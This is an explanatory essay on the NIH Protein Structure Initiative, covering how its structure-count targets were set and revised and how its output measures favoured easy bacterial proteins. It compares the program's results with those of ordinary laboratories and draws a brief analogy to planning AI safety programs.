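# The NIH Protein Structure Initiative and the risk of optimizing output counts

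## What was the Protein Structure Initiative, and why did it aim at thousands of structures?

The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) was a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) program that paid large centers to determine the three-dimensional structures of many proteins. A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space, which scientists find by experiment. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that supports basic biology, ran the program from 2000 to 2015. Its researchers determined nearly 7,000 structures in that time, according to Goodsell, who wrote a series of articles about them. The program belonged to structural genomics, a young field whose practitioners solve structures on a large scale and choose most of their targets from gene sequences rather than from questions about particular proteins.

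Structures are outputs, things a program produces and can count. An outcome is the change in knowledge or practice that the outputs are meant to bring about. NIGMS hoped the structures would help biologists learn what unfamiliar proteins do, design better experiments and find medicines faster. Nobody can count those benefits directly, so managers track a proxy measure, a quantity that is easier to measure and stands in for them. For the PSI, the main proxy was the number of new structures. NIGMS's 2007 *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, written by outside scientists, praised the output but judged most of it to be of little use to biology. A program can produce many outputs with little benefit because the count draws effort away from more valuable work, because work that was reasonable to try takes a long time to become useful, or because good results never reach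 the people who could use them.

People who plan AI safety programs face a similar problem, since they can easily count papers and benchmarks but not reductions in risk. The PSI is a finished program they can study, with stated goals, published budgets and a critical review from halfway through.

### How scientists find a structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. A gene determines their order, which is called the protein's sequence. In the cell, the chain usually folds into a compact shape that strongly affects what the protein can do. An enzyme, for instance, has a pocket in its surface that fits the molecule it acts on. By the late 1990s, biologists could read sequences quickly, but determining shapes took much longer.

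The PSI relied on two methods, which RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure* explains for newcomers. In X-ray crystallography, researchers purify the protein, grow a crystal of it and put the crystal in an intense X-ray beam, which it scatters into a pattern of spots. They recover the phase of the wave behind each spot, which is difficult, then use the spots and phases to compute a map of the protein's electrons and fit the atoms into it. The result can show every atom, but the method needs a crystal in which a great many copies of the protein line up the same way. It therefore suits rigid proteins, and flexible stretches are too blurred to appear in the map.

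Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy does not require a crystal. Researchers put the purified protein in a strong magnetic field, probe it with radio waves, and use the response to work out which atomic nuclei lie close together. They then build models that fit these distances. NMR works well for flexible proteins but poorly for large ones, whose signals overlap.

NMR was also slow. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting* (1998), which records discussions at an April 1998 planning workshop, reports that a synchrotron (an accelerator that produces very bright X-rays) could in the best cases collect a crystal's data in under an hour, while NMR took several weeks. The scientists at the workshop estimated that matching one synchrotron beamline would take 20 to 40 NMR machines running full-time. Crystallography would therefore produce most of the structures, and the program would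 depend on proteins that crystallize.

Researchers deposit finished structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that dates from 1971. According to RCSB PDB's *PDB Overview*, a typical entry lists the atoms and their positions, along with details of the experiment and of any small molecules that came with the protein. At the end of 2000 the archive held 11,560 protein-only entries (RCSB PDB, *PDB Statistics*). Its growth was impressive, but NIGMS (2007), in a history of the program, recalled that the discussion started with a complaint that new and unique structures were not keeping pace with the total.

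### Families and models

The Protein Structure Initiative planned to solve the structures of some proteins and compute the rest, which works only because proteins come in families. EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, defines a protein family as a group of proteins with a common evolutionary origin, which shows in their related functions and similar sequences or structures. Shape changes more slowly than sequence as proteins evolve, so two relatives can differ in most of their amino acids and still fold in much the same way.

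Homology modeling relies on this. The modeler looks for a relative whose structure is already in the PDB (the template), aligns the two sequences, and copies the template's backbone wherever they correspond. The modeler then builds the loops that the template lacks and adds the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone. Any of these steps can go wrong, but a bad alignment is among the worst errors because it puts whole stretches of the chain in the wrong place.

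A model's reliability depends mostly on sequence identity, the percentage of aligned positions at which target and template have the same amino acid. Andrej Sali, then at Rockefeller University, presented figures on this relationship at a February 1999 workshop on target selection, and NIGMS (1999) published them in its meeting report. Accuracy here means the share of the chain's central carbon atoms, one per amino acid, that the model places within 3.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their true position.

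| Identity to the template | Accuracy of the model | What a biologist can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 30% | Sometimes under half of the atoms within 3.5 Å | Recognize the overall fold, often guess the approximate function |
| About 35% | 85% of the atoms within 3.5 Å | Locate a binding site, estimate the size of the molecule that fits it |
| 50% or more | Close to that of a low-resolution crystal structure | Test by computer how small molecules dock |

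Sali concluded that the information in a model rises sharply above 30% identity, and that structural genomics should put every known sequence at least that close to a solved structure. John Moult of the University of Maryland, who reviewed how well biologists could infer function from models, preferred 40%. The PSI later adopted the 30% threshold. Its planners called a structure novel if the PDB held no relative above about 30% identity at the time of deposit.

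### Where the thousands came from

In April 1998, biologists expected the Human Genome Project to finish sequencing human DNA by 2005 and to reveal about 100,000 proteins. (Later counts of human protein-coding genes were nearer 20,000.) Solving 100,000 structures was out of reach, but participants at a meeting that month estimated that the proteins would fall into only about 10,000 families if grouped at 25 to 35% sequence identity. More sensitive comparisons might merge these into 3,000 to 5,000 superfamilies, whose members fold alike even when their sequences no longer look related. If researchers solved one structure in each group, computers could model the others.

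The PDB already covered about 1,200 superfamilies, so at least 2,000 or so new structures were needed. The participants knew that this minimum would not produce good models for every family, since experience suggested that modelers needed three to five solved structures per family. They still thought several thousand new structures were feasible in five to ten years, and they compared the eventual catalogue of shapes to the periodic table.

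The February 1999 workshop made the trade-off explicit. Four of its contributors defined the effort *r* as the number of structures solved by experiment divided by the number of proteins with a model. At *r* = 1, experimenters solve everything. If every protein must have a template at 35% identity or better, *r* falls to between 0.06 and 0.1, or roughly one experiment for every 10 to 16 proteins. Databases then held about 200,000 distinct protein sequences, and 0.06 × 200,000 gives 12,000 structures, the figure that the NIGMS report carried. (The upper end of the range would give 20,000.)

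The target number of structures depended on a decision about how accurate the models had to be. Sali (1998) estimated in *100,000 protein structures for the biologist*, a review of an earlier meeting in New Jersey, that about 10,000 structures were needed. He also reported a suggestion from David Eisenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, that the field should solve 100,000 to get more accurate models.

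Sali's review also made an economic case. A structure cost about $200,000 at the time, and he expected large centers to lower that to perhaps less than $20,000 through scale, automation and parallel work. At $20,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $200 million instead of $2 billion. He thought the field could finish them in five years without any new discovery. Yet he also estimated that better modeling methods might be worth several years of experimental output, which suggests spending some of the money on those methods instead.

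### Early doubts

The planners disagreed about how much a structure is worth by itself. Sali held that a protein's structure is "worth determining if we do not know it", for whatever reason. Gregory Petsko, a biochemist at Brandeis University, told the February 1999 workshop not to oversell the benefits for drug design and showed examples of structures that had given no significant insight into what the proteins do. He wanted experiments on function as well.

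The optimists had some evidence. American pilot projects had already solved about a dozen structures, and where nobody had known the protein's function, the researchers easily got some insight into it in all but one case. Sung-Hou Kim's group at Berkeley had also predicted the biochemical function of two microbial proteins from their structures alone, and experiments then confirmed both predictions. But the sample was very small, and several leaders of these groups went on to run PSI centers.

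Some participants at a planning meeting in November 1998 feared that a large program would take money from ordinary research grants, and some pointed out that production work would often make a poor training project for students (NIGMS 1998). Marvin Cassman, the director of NIGMS, assured them that the program would not compete with regular grants and that the institute would seek additional funds for it.

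### What the planners borrowed from the Human Genome Project

The genome project gave the Protein Structure Initiative an argument for completeness, a form of organization and a standard of success. Biologists at first sequenced only the stretches of DNA that already interested them. As sequencing got cheaper, they found it informative to sequence regions of unknown function too, and eventually whole genomes. The April 1998 participants expected the same to happen with protein structures, which made it reasonable to solve a protein's structure before anyone had a question about the protein.

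Genome sequencing had moved into large centers with lower unit costs, and the workshop participants wanted "protein structure factories" along the same lines, starting with pilot projects. In November the advisers urged NIGMS to fund about six research centers, with a total budget of about $20 million, instead of the smaller grants it had in mind. In its call for production centers, *Large-Scale Centers for the Protein Structure Initiative* (2004), NIGMS wrote that it expected the collection of structures to affect biology and medicine in a way similar to the human genome.

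The comparison was weak in two places, and the planners could see at least part of this. Sequencing a genome ends at the last base, but the number of protein families depends on where one draws the line between them and on how many sequences are known. The February 1999 participants expected the number of known sequences to grow five- to tenfold within a few years. Better comparison methods would probably reduce the number of families by merging some, and the participants treated the net effect on the size of the task as unknown.

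The other difference is that proteins do not behave as uniformly as DNA. Some are easy to produce in bacteria and crystallize, while others are difficult at both steps. The April 1998 participants thought that neither protein production nor crystal growth would hold the project up at first; Sali thought that getting good protein samples probably would. The proposed remedy was to be flexible about which proteins to study. Since any member of a family could represent the others, a center could drop a difficult protein and try a related one. The program could also start with the "easy ones" and leave for later the proteins that sit in cell membranes, which made up at least a fifth of the total and were very hard to crystallize.

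### Three phases

NIGMS announced the initiative in June 1999. It was a directed program, in which managers choose the goal and pay teams to reach it instead of funding researchers' own proposals. The production centers worked under cooperative agreements, which required them to coordinate with one another and gave NIH staff and outside advisers a part in setting goals. A focused research organization takes this approach further, as a time-limited non-profit team that exists to deliver one defined tool, dataset or method. The PSI was looser, running through consortia of universities, national laboratories and companies over three rounds of awards.

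PSI-1, the pilot phase, lasted from September 2000 to June 2005. NIGMS set up seven centers in 2000 and two more in 2001 to test whether anyone could solve protein structures on a production line, from gene to finished coordinates, and to build the robots and software for it.

PSI-2, the production phase, ran from July 2005 to June 2010. Four large centers solved many structures, most of them from big protein families in which no structure had yet been solved, while six smaller centers worked on difficult proteins and technical bottlenecks. The goal, as in the workshops, was to solve enough structures, spread widely enough, that computers could reliably model most other proteins.

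The next phase, PSI:Biology, ran from July 2010 until the NIH closed the program in 2015. *Centers for High-Throughput Structure Determination (U54)* (2009), NIGMS's call for the main centers, described a significant shift in focus. With the production lines already in place, the new phase would test whether they could help with a broad range of biological problems. NIGMS expected the centers to spend about 70% of their effort on work with outside partners and on proteins that other scientists had nominated.

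The first two phases cost far more than the advisers of 1998 had discussed. The 2007 panel put total funding at $340.6 million for PSI-1 and a projected $424.8 million for PSI-2, or $765.4 million together. Other figures are lower. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative (Pilot Phase) Fact Sheet* gives $270 million for PSI-1, and John Norvell, who directed the program, called it a ten-year, $600 million effort in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. Most of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes. The yearly budgets for the nine pilot centers, listed in NIGMS's answers to common questions, add up to $265 million, close to the fact sheet's total. The panel also counted related spending, such as the synchrotron beamlines that pushed the 2003 budget to $107.7 million. For PSI:Biology, NIGMS planned on at least $37.7 million and at most $69.9 million, which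 was the PSI's budget at the time.

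## What did the program count, and which proteins did its production line favour?

### How 10,000 structures became 3,000

The planners' estimate of about 10,000 structures became a goal before anyone had built a production line. In February 1999, participants at the target-selection workshop offered "10,000 structures within 5 years" as a reasonable challenge, which NIGMS recorded as a challenge for all the world's structural genomics projects together. By early 2001, the target was for the PSI alone. Machalek wrote in *From Genes to Proteins*, an article about the first awards, that the researchers aimed to solve about 10,000 unique structures in ten years, with five years for scaling up and five at full speed. They would then have structures for one or two members of each protein family. NIGMS expected each center to eventually produce 100 to 200 structures a year.

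Advisers who visited all nine centers in early 2003 found none that had reached 100 a year, according to NIGMS's *Report to NIH Council on the Overall Progress*. In February 2005 the NIGMS press release *The Shapes of Life* put the ultimate goal at 4,000 to 6,000 unique proteins and did not mention the old figure of 10,000. A month later *Structural Genomics, Round 2* (Service, 2005), a news feature in *Science*, reported that the program's leaders now regarded the 10,000 as little more than an optimistic guess.

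| Date | Goal | What it applied to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1999 | 10,000 structures in 5 years | All structural genomics projects worldwide |
| Early 2001 | About 10,000 unique structures in 10 years | The whole PSI |
| April 2004 | 4,000 to 5,000 structures in 5 years | The production phase, PSI-2 |
| February 2005 | 4,000 to 6,000 unique proteins | The whole PSI |
| January 2007 | More than 3,000 structures, or more than 4,000 with the pilot phase | PSI-2, then the whole PSI |

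Slow growth and a tight budget explain part of the cut. NIGMS had hoped to raise the PSI's yearly budget from $68 million to $75 million for the start of PSI-2, but by March 2005 it expected $64.5 million. The planners had also changed their minds about how good the models needed to be.

They had discussed this at a workshop in November 2003. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative Workshop on Target Selection* gives estimates of the number of structures needed, ranging from under 2,500 to 170,000. Christine Orengo, who classifies protein families, calculated the high figure, the number needed to build a reliable model of every sequenced protein that had no solved relative at 35% identity. The low figure would cover about 70% of proteins by solving one structure for each of the largest superfamilies, but the models for most of their members would be much rougher. Steven Brenner proposed the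 5,000 largest families in Pfam, a public database of protein families, as a tractable middle course. These families included 75% of the sequences in two big protein databases.

In its April 2004 call for production centers, NIGMS chose coarse coverage, meaning few structures for large families of loosely related proteins. It acknowledged that models of distant relatives would be only moderately accurate and less suited to studying what proteins do. So the target fell partly because NIGMS now promised less from each structure, giving up the accuracy that biologists most needed. The choice was still defensible because a small number of very large families contain most known proteins, so a program with limited money can cover many proteins by starting with those families.

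The new number also matched what the centers could produce. NIGMS planned for up to five production centers making about 200 structures a year each, or 5,000 in five years (4,000 with four centers). Service noted that the 4,000 to 6,000 structures now within reach were about as many as the program's leaders believed modelers would need. The match suited the program, but sixteen months earlier estimates of the need had differed by a factor of nearly 70. Estimates of the number of protein families had meanwhile grown to 40,000, four times the 1998 figure.

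### What the managers counted

The goal of 3,000 structures depended on what counted as a structure. NIGMS's *Mission Statement* (January 2007) set out the criteria in 43 measures of success, grouped under structures, technology and outreach. Guy Montelione, who chaired the subcommittee behind the list, and Ian Wilson, who sat on it, both directed PSI centers. They therefore helped choose the measures NIGMS would apply to their own work, though they also knew better than most what a production line could do.

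Four of the measures count structures, each by a different rule:

- *Total structures* are all the entries that the centers deposited in the PDB, including repeats of the same protein.
- *Distinct structures* are those of proteins whose sequences differ clearly from any already in the PDB. A change of a few amino acids is not enough.
- *Novel structures* are those that pass the 30% identity test on the day of deposit.
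- *First structures in a family* open up a family that had none. NIGMS recorded the size of the family as well.

NIGMS sensibly based its promise of more than 3,000 structures on distinct structures rather than novel ones. A center might choose a protein when nobody had solved a relative, work on it for a year, and then find that another laboratory had deposited a relative first. That year's work would not add to a count of novel structures. NIGMS also wanted several structures from each of the largest and most varied families, and most of those would not be novel either. It expected a majority of the 3,000 to be novel but did not promise this. NIH used a different label in a later funding call, which described the goal of PSI-2 as about 4,000 "unique" structures.

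Suppose a center picks a bacterial protein 150 amino acids long, from a family of 400 proteins with no solved structures. The protein forms three kinds of crystal. The center solves all three and deposits three entries, and modelers can now build acceptable models of 250 relatives. A second center solves three different members of the same family, each about 45% identical to the others, using one crystal for each, and deposits them one after another.

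| Measure | One protein in three crystal forms | Three relatives, one crystal each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total structures | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct structures (the promised 3,000) | 1 | 3 |
| Novel structures | 1 | 1 |
| First structures in a family | 1 | 1 |
| Amino acids in distinct structures | 150 | about 450 |
| Proteins that nobody could model before | 250 | 250 or somewhat more |
| Structures with substantially new biomedical insights | 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 |

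The distinct count correctly excludes the repeats. But the second center has made three times as much progress towards the promised total as the first, while enabling modelers to work on only one family and perhaps a few dozen extra proteins.

Suppose that the first center had solved its protein once alone and twice more with different molecules bound to it. The bound structures would show how the protein interacts with those molecules, which is often what a biochemist wants to know. But the center would get the same counts as for three structures of the protein alone, with three in total and one towards the 3,000. Thomas Steitz, a biochemist at Yale, told Service that most PSI structures were "irrelevant" to understanding how the proteins work, because they were not bound to their targets. Solving a protein again with its target bound did not raise a center's distinct count.

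Modeling leverage, the number of other proteins that can be modeled from one solved structure, came closer to the program's purpose. But NIGMS admitted that the field had no accepted standard for judging a model's accuracy, so the subcommittee defined leverage by sequence similarity. This measure counted the models that someone could build in principle, whether or not anyone had built or wanted them.

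Cost per structure was too close to the structure count to be an independent check on it. NIGMS defined the total cost as everything it awarded to a center in a year, so a center with a fixed award could lower its cost per structure only by solving more structures. At the planned $12 million a year, 200 structures cost $60,000 each. To reach the $50,000 that NIGMS called essential in 2004, a center would have had to solve 240.

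The list did include results that biologists would care about. One measure was the number of structures that suggested a previously unrecognized biochemical function, and another was the "Number of Experimental Structures that Provide Substantially New Biomedical Insights". But a structure that opens a new line of research and one that gets a paragraph in a review both count equally in such a total. NIGMS also set no goal for the number of insights, although it had set one for distinct structures.

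For outreach, the centers reported publications, citations, seminars, students trained, and workshop attendance, among other things. The archive's managers reported downloads. NIGMS cautioned that downloads would understate use, since scientists also work with copies offline. Downloads could also overstate use, because a laboratory that copies the whole archive downloads every PSI structure without looking at any of them. Papers written jointly with outside scientists and materials sent to them would be better evidence of use, and the list included both.

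Some of the 43 measures mattered more to a center than others. NIGMS told applicants in 2004 that it could reduce or withhold funds if a center missed its milestones, and its program directors were responsible for negotiating those milestones "on throughput and costs". At the 2003 workshop, Stephen Burley had urged the centers to publish standard productivity statistics every quarter. Applicants for the production awards also had to list the unique structures they had solved in the past five years.

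The PSI deliberately emphasized structures and left most research on protein function to others. NIGMS's *Report to National Advisory General Medical Sciences Council* records what the program's advisers told the institute in December 2002. They felt strongly that the emphasis on structures should continue. They also advised against setting aside PSI money for experiments on function, though they were relieved that NIGMS could pay for some through supplements.

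### From gene to deposited structure

Service counted nine technical steps between a gene and a structure. *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* (Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues, 2010) describes in detail the version used at the Joint Center for Structural Genomics (JCSG) in California, one of the four production centers. The work went roughly as follows.

1. *Selection.* Software estimated each protein's chance of success before anyone touched a test tube.
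2. *Cloning.* Staff copied the gene into DNA that bacteria can carry. They usually prepared several relatives of the protein, or shortened versions of it, at the same time.
3. *Expression.* The bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, made the protein. The center ran a small batch first to see whether the protein looked likely to crystallize.
4. *Purification.* Staff separated the protein from everything else in the cell.
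5. *Crystallization.* Robots mixed tiny drops of protein with many different solutions and cameras watched for crystals. One robot that the JCSG was building in 2005 could run 400,000 such trials a month.
6. *X-ray measurement.* Staff tested the crystals and sent the best to a synchrotron, where a robot could measure up to 96 of them without a break.
7. *Structure solution.* Crystallographers turned the measurements into atomic coordinates and checked them.
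8. *Deposit.* The coordinates went to the PDB, which for PSI-2 had to receive them within four weeks of the end of refinement. The cloned genes went to a repository from which other scientists could order them.

Proteins dropped out at every step. Service reported that the pilot centers got protein from 57% of the genes they cloned, could purify 28% of the proteins they expressed, and solved the structures of 2% to 10% of all the proteins they had targeted.

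If the center clones all of 1,000 targets, it expresses 570, purifies 28% of those 570 (about 160), and solves between 20 and 100. So between one in eight and five in eight of the purified proteins become structures, which is too wide a range to be much use. Wernimont and Edwards (2009) reported a narrower one in *In Situ Proteolysis to Generate Crystals for Structure Determination*. Of every 100 purified proteins in crystallization trials, about 30 form crystals, and only 13 to 15 form crystals good enough to solve. At that rate, the 160 purified proteins would yield 21 to 24 structures, near the bottom of Service's range.

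An infectious disease center outside the PSI published how many targets it lost at each step. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* reports 4,178 cloned targets, which the table below scales to 1,000.

| Stage | PSI pilot centers, 2005 | Infectious disease center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expressed | 570 | 569 (soluble protein only) |
| Purified | 160 | 355 |
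| Usable crystals | not given | 174 |
| Solved | 20 to 100 | 57 |

The infectious disease center solved 240 targets, about 6% of the 4,178 it had cloned and about 3% of the 7,564 it had approved. A comparison of two centers' success rates can easily be off by a factor of two if one rate is based on cloned targets and the other on approved targets.

*The structural genomics experimental pipeline* (2004) tracked public target lists from projects around the world for 16 months and found no clear bottleneck. A target had about a 45% chance of getting through each of four stages (cloning, expression, purification and crystallization), so about 41 of every 1,000 targets would get through all four. Wilson, who led the JCSG, told Service that even a 90% success rate at each step would leave little at the end. With nine steps, it would leave 39%. Even a large improvement at one step could therefore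 raise the total by only a limited amount.

### Why the easy proteins won

If only one target in twenty yields a structure, it makes sense not to depend on any single target. The family strategy made this easy because any member could represent the rest. If each relative has an independent 5% chance of success, a center that tries ten has a 40% chance of solving at least one, and a center that tries twenty has a 64% chance. Relatives tend to share the same difficulties, so the true gain is smaller. In its 2004 review of the pilot phase, NIGMS still concluded that trying several targets per family significantly raised the odds of getting a structure.

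The program chose proteins in two steps. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) Recommendations on Target Selection* describes how the four production centers jointly ranked protein families, mainly by size and diversity, then took turns picking from the list. This kept large families at the top of the list and prevented duplicate work. Each center then used its own methods to decide which members of a family to try. Some centers looked for a link to disease or a known function, but a center that had to solve 200 structures a year also had a strong incentive to try the members most likely to crystallize.

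The proteins the production line favoured were mostly bacterial. *E. coli* is a cheap and fast way to make proteins, and it often makes other bacteria's proteins well. Participants at the 2003 workshop reported that it did poorly with many proteins from humans, mice and worms. The main alternative, making the protein in virus-infected insect cells, was slower, more expensive and unsuitable for large-scale work. Proteins from higher organisms are also often long chains of several domains, which are units that fold on their own. The whole chain is hard to crystallize, and researchers could not reliably predict where to cut it.

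Adam Godzik, a bioinformatician at the JCSG, suggested a way around this at the workshop, which he called the "bacterialization of the mouse proteome". About 65% of mouse proteins have a bacterial relative, so a center could solve the structure of the bacterial protein and use it to model the mouse protein. He acknowledged that many mouse proteins would still have to be studied directly. Other planners also considered which families they could reach through bacteria. *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* discusses this as a practical question for centers that try several relatives at once, and notes that returns would diminish once the few very large families were done.

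Small proteins had an advantage in the count as well as in the laboratory. A single domain of 100 amino acids counted as one distinct structure, the same as a whole protein five times as long. NIGMS knew this and had the centers report the number of amino acids too, to reflect "the value and challenge" of larger structures, but it did not promise any particular number.

Proteins that sit in cell membranes were at a disadvantage on both grounds. Researchers have to extract them from the membrane with detergent and then keep them stable. Douglas Rees told the workshop that laboratories had determined only about 40 unique structures of them. He put the chance of solving any particular one at roughly 10%, about the same as for soluble proteins from higher organisms. That is no worse than the production centers' overall rate, most likely because Rees had in mind specialists who persist with one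 protein, whereas production centers make a few quick attempts at each target and move on.

The JCSG built and tested its production line on the complete set of proteins from *Thermotoga maritima*, a heat-loving bacterium. By 2010 it had solved more than 1,000 structures, over 80% of them novel. Elsliger and colleagues say that the vast majority were bacterial because the line was built on bacterial proteins. *The challenge of protein structure determination* presents a "crystallization feasibility" score based on the features of proteins that had succeeded or failed in the past. The JCSG later used this score to choose easy targets more systematically, and its success rate rose. A center can raise its success rate by improving its methods or by choosing easier proteins, and the rate alone does not show which happened. The JCSG apparently did both, since its staff also said that proteins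 they had found challenging in the pilot phase were now fairly routine.

The difference between bacterial and other proteins was sometimes small. At the infectious disease center, 57% of bacterial proteins and 56% of those from more complex organisms were soluble. But most of the proteins from more complex organisms were probably from parasites rather than humans, and success rates ranged from 1% to 18% across genera.

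NIGMS tried to protect the harder work by funding the smaller specialized centers and setting quotas for the production centers. The 2004 plan assigned 60% to 70% of the production centers' effort to broad coverage and split the rest evenly between a biomedical theme of each center's choice and proteins that other scientists nominated. The planners knew that nominated proteins would take more effort. By 2007 they were allotting about 15% of the centers' effort to these proteins and expecting at least 100 to 300 structures from them, which is 3% to 10% of the promised 3,000. By that estimate, a nominated protein took 1.5 to 4.5 times as much effort as the average structure, so a center could raise its count by accepting as few nominations as the rules allowed.

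### The 2005 argument over production

Before NIGMS chose the production centers, structural biologists argued over whether the methods were ready. Brian Matthews, a physicist at the University of Oregon who chaired the program's advisory board, thought the time was right. Raymond Stevens, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, admired the new technology but told Service that it was premature to start production centers before the technology improved.

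Stevens's evidence was the success rate, the share of targets that became structures, which had hardly changed since the start. The centers solved more structures each year mainly because they started work on more targets. Stevens wanted phase two to concentrate on the steps where proteins were being lost, since a better method for making or crystallizing proteins would help with the difficult proteins too.

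Production centers and specialized centers competed for the same expected budget of $64.5 million. Five production centers at $12 million each would have left only $4.5 million for the six specialized centers. Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, said it was hard to imagine funding fewer than three production centers, which would leave $28.5 million. NIGMS eventually funded four, which at $12 million each would have left $16.5 million, or less than $3 million for each specialized center.

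Few of Stevens's colleagues agreed with him, and those who disagreed gave different reasons. Wilson argued that the program should use the production centers it had already paid for. Stopping production would indeed have wasted equipment and trained staff, but this argument leaves open which proteins the centers should make.

Thomas Terwilliger of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who led a consortium working on tuberculosis proteins, said that the low success rate was not a major problem because researchers could usually find another protein in the same family that worked. This is a sound way to cover families, but both his answer and the 3,000 count assume that family members are interchangeable, which is true only for someone who wants the general shape. A scientist studying a human enzyme gets at best a rough model from a bacterial relative with 25% sequence identity, and that model may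 well be wrong around the pocket where a drug would bind.

Montelione replied that the new production centers would spend about a third of their money on improving technology. Stevens doubted this, saying there would be "so much pressure to produce structures" that technology would become a lower priority.

The JCSG's later history partly supports his argument. The center continued to develop technology, and when existing ways of cloning genes proved too expensive or too inflexible, its staff invented a new one. It went from 100 novel structures a year at the end of the pilot phase to more than 200 structures a year midway through PSI-2, still with a high share of novel ones, and lowered its costs. But its staff also wrote that they had geared their innovation towards what the pipeline could use, with cost-benefit analysis as a guide. That was good engineering for a production line, but it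 meant that the need for output influenced which technical problems the center worked on. A method that would rescue one difficult human protein in fifty was a low priority. The specialized centers were supposed to fill that gap, with much less money.

### What other laboratories took up

Many of the PSI's methods were useful to scientists who had no interest in its structures. In 2002 the program's advisers praised its advances in cloning, protein production and crystallization from tiny drops, and expected structural biology as a whole to benefit. Purified protein is scarce, and using drops measured in billionths of a liter lets a laboratory try many more conditions with the same sample. NIGMS's list of advances from the pilot phase also included auto-induction, a way of growing bacteria so that they start making the target protein without anyone adding a chemical at the right moment. It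 gave ten times as much protein from the same volume of culture. By 2005, according to Norvell, companies were selling some of the program's robots and automated tools to ordinary structural biology laboratories.

How much credit the PSI deserves for this is harder to settle. Elsliger and colleagues trace many crystallization robots, protein-production devices and software packages to the PSI and to structural genomics centers elsewhere. They worked at a PSI center and had an interest in the answer, but they conceded that the centers had not always invented the methods and that some people might expect the same progress without them. They claim that the centers replaced laboratory folklore with statistics by testing methods on thousands of proteins, which an ordinary laboratory working on three proteins cannot do. Staff at a crystallography facility in Paris, outside the program, wrote in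 *High-Throughput Crystallization Pipeline at the Crystallography Core Facility of the Institut Pasteur* that structural biologists had certainly benefited from the technology, while noting the criticism of the programs' funding, choice of targets and high losses.

The 2007 measures missed some of this benefit. NIGMS asked the centers to report the adoption of their technologies "by PSI and other structural genomics centers", which left out the ordinary laboratories where most structural biologists worked. Other benefits would have looked trivial as numbers. The JCSG kept a public collection of the raw X-ray images behind each of its structures, along with the files from every later stage of the work. In 2010 the collection had 72 registered users. Many were students and young researchers learning crystallography, and software developers also used it to test new crystallography programs.

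## How much did it produce, and how did the results compare with ordinary laboratories?

The groups that became PSI centers had solved 50 structures by September 2000, when the pilot awards began. They added 46 in the first year and 379 in the fourth, according to a chart in *Science* (2008). Their total reached 1,249 in July 2005, when the pilot phase ended, 2,943 in March 2008, and nearly 7,000 by 2015. After March 2008 the centers averaged about 550 structures a year, down from 747 in the year to July 2007. The pace probably fell because they took on harder proteins under PSI:Biology.

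PSI-2 was roughly on schedule to produce the 3,000 or more structures that NIGMS had promised. *Structural genomics is the largest contributor of novel structural leverage* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2009) reports that the four production centers had deposited almost 2,000 after three years of the five-year phase.

### How new the structures were

The most detailed comparison with ordinary laboratories is Chandonia and Brenner's *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006). Both disclosed that they worked at the Berkeley Structural Genomics Center, one of the nine pilot centers. They listed every protein that structural genomics centers had reported as solved by the start of February 2005, dated each one by its first public report, and checked which structures were already known on that date. They compared the centers' results with the 17,096 PDB entries that other laboratories had contributed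 since January 2000.

A much larger share of the PSI's structures were novel. Of its 1,032 solved proteins, 597 (58%) were novel and 211 (20%) were the first solved in their Pfam family, compared with 15% and 5% of the other laboratories' entries.

Most of this gap comes from repeats. Chandonia and Brenner generally counted a protein once for a PSI center, however many times the center had solved it, but they counted every entry from an ordinary laboratory. Over ten years, more than 70% of the protein domains that ordinary laboratories solved came from proteins whose structures were already known, perhaps now with a mutation or another molecule bound. After excluding structures at least 95% identical to an earlier one, 63% of the PSI's remaining 950 structures were novel and 22% were the first from their protein family, compared with 47% and 17% of the other laboratories' 5,362. When ordinary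 laboratories chose proteins that nobody had solved, their choices were only somewhat more conventional than those of PSI centers.

In 2000 Brenner and Michael Levitt of Stanford University predicted that centers could raise the share of new folds and superfamilies to about 40% by avoiding relatives of known structures. The PSI centers reached only 16%, compared with 4% elsewhere. At four of the nine centers, more than half of the structures were not novel. Chandonia and Brenner saw some good reasons for this, such as a medical theme that called for several members of one family, or another laboratory depositing a related structure when a center had nearly finished its own. But they also thought laboratories could save at least 4% to 8% of the centers' effort by announcing the sequences of solved proteins sooner.

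A count of structures alone would not have shown these differences. Perkel reported in *Structural bio meeting folds* that Japan's RIKEN institute deposited 1,347 structures between 2002 and 2005, while the PSI deposited about 1,300 between 2000 and 2005. By that count, RIKEN was faster, but in Chandonia and Brenner's data only 7% of its solved proteins were the first in their family, about a third of the PSI's rate.

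Published figures for the PSI's share of the world's novel structures vary widely. *Science* put it at about 40% over seven years. It also said Chandonia and Brenner had found that PSI centers accounted for about half, but their figure covered structural genomics centers worldwide and counted only new families in the last year of the study. The PSI accounted for about a third of those families. Chandonia and Brenner's counts for the whole period from 2000 to January 2005 put the PSI's share of novel structures at 17%, and Nair and colleagues put it at a little over 20% for the first three years of PSI-2.

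Even a large share of new protein families is a weak achievement if other laboratories would have solved them anyway. Chandonia and Brenner found that laboratories worldwide had been solving the first structure in about 20 Pfam families a month since 1999, before the PSI began. As the structural genomics centers solved more of these first structures, ordinary laboratories solved fewer, and the total stayed level. Either the centers took over work that others would have done, or they kept the rate from falling as the others ran out of families they could solve.

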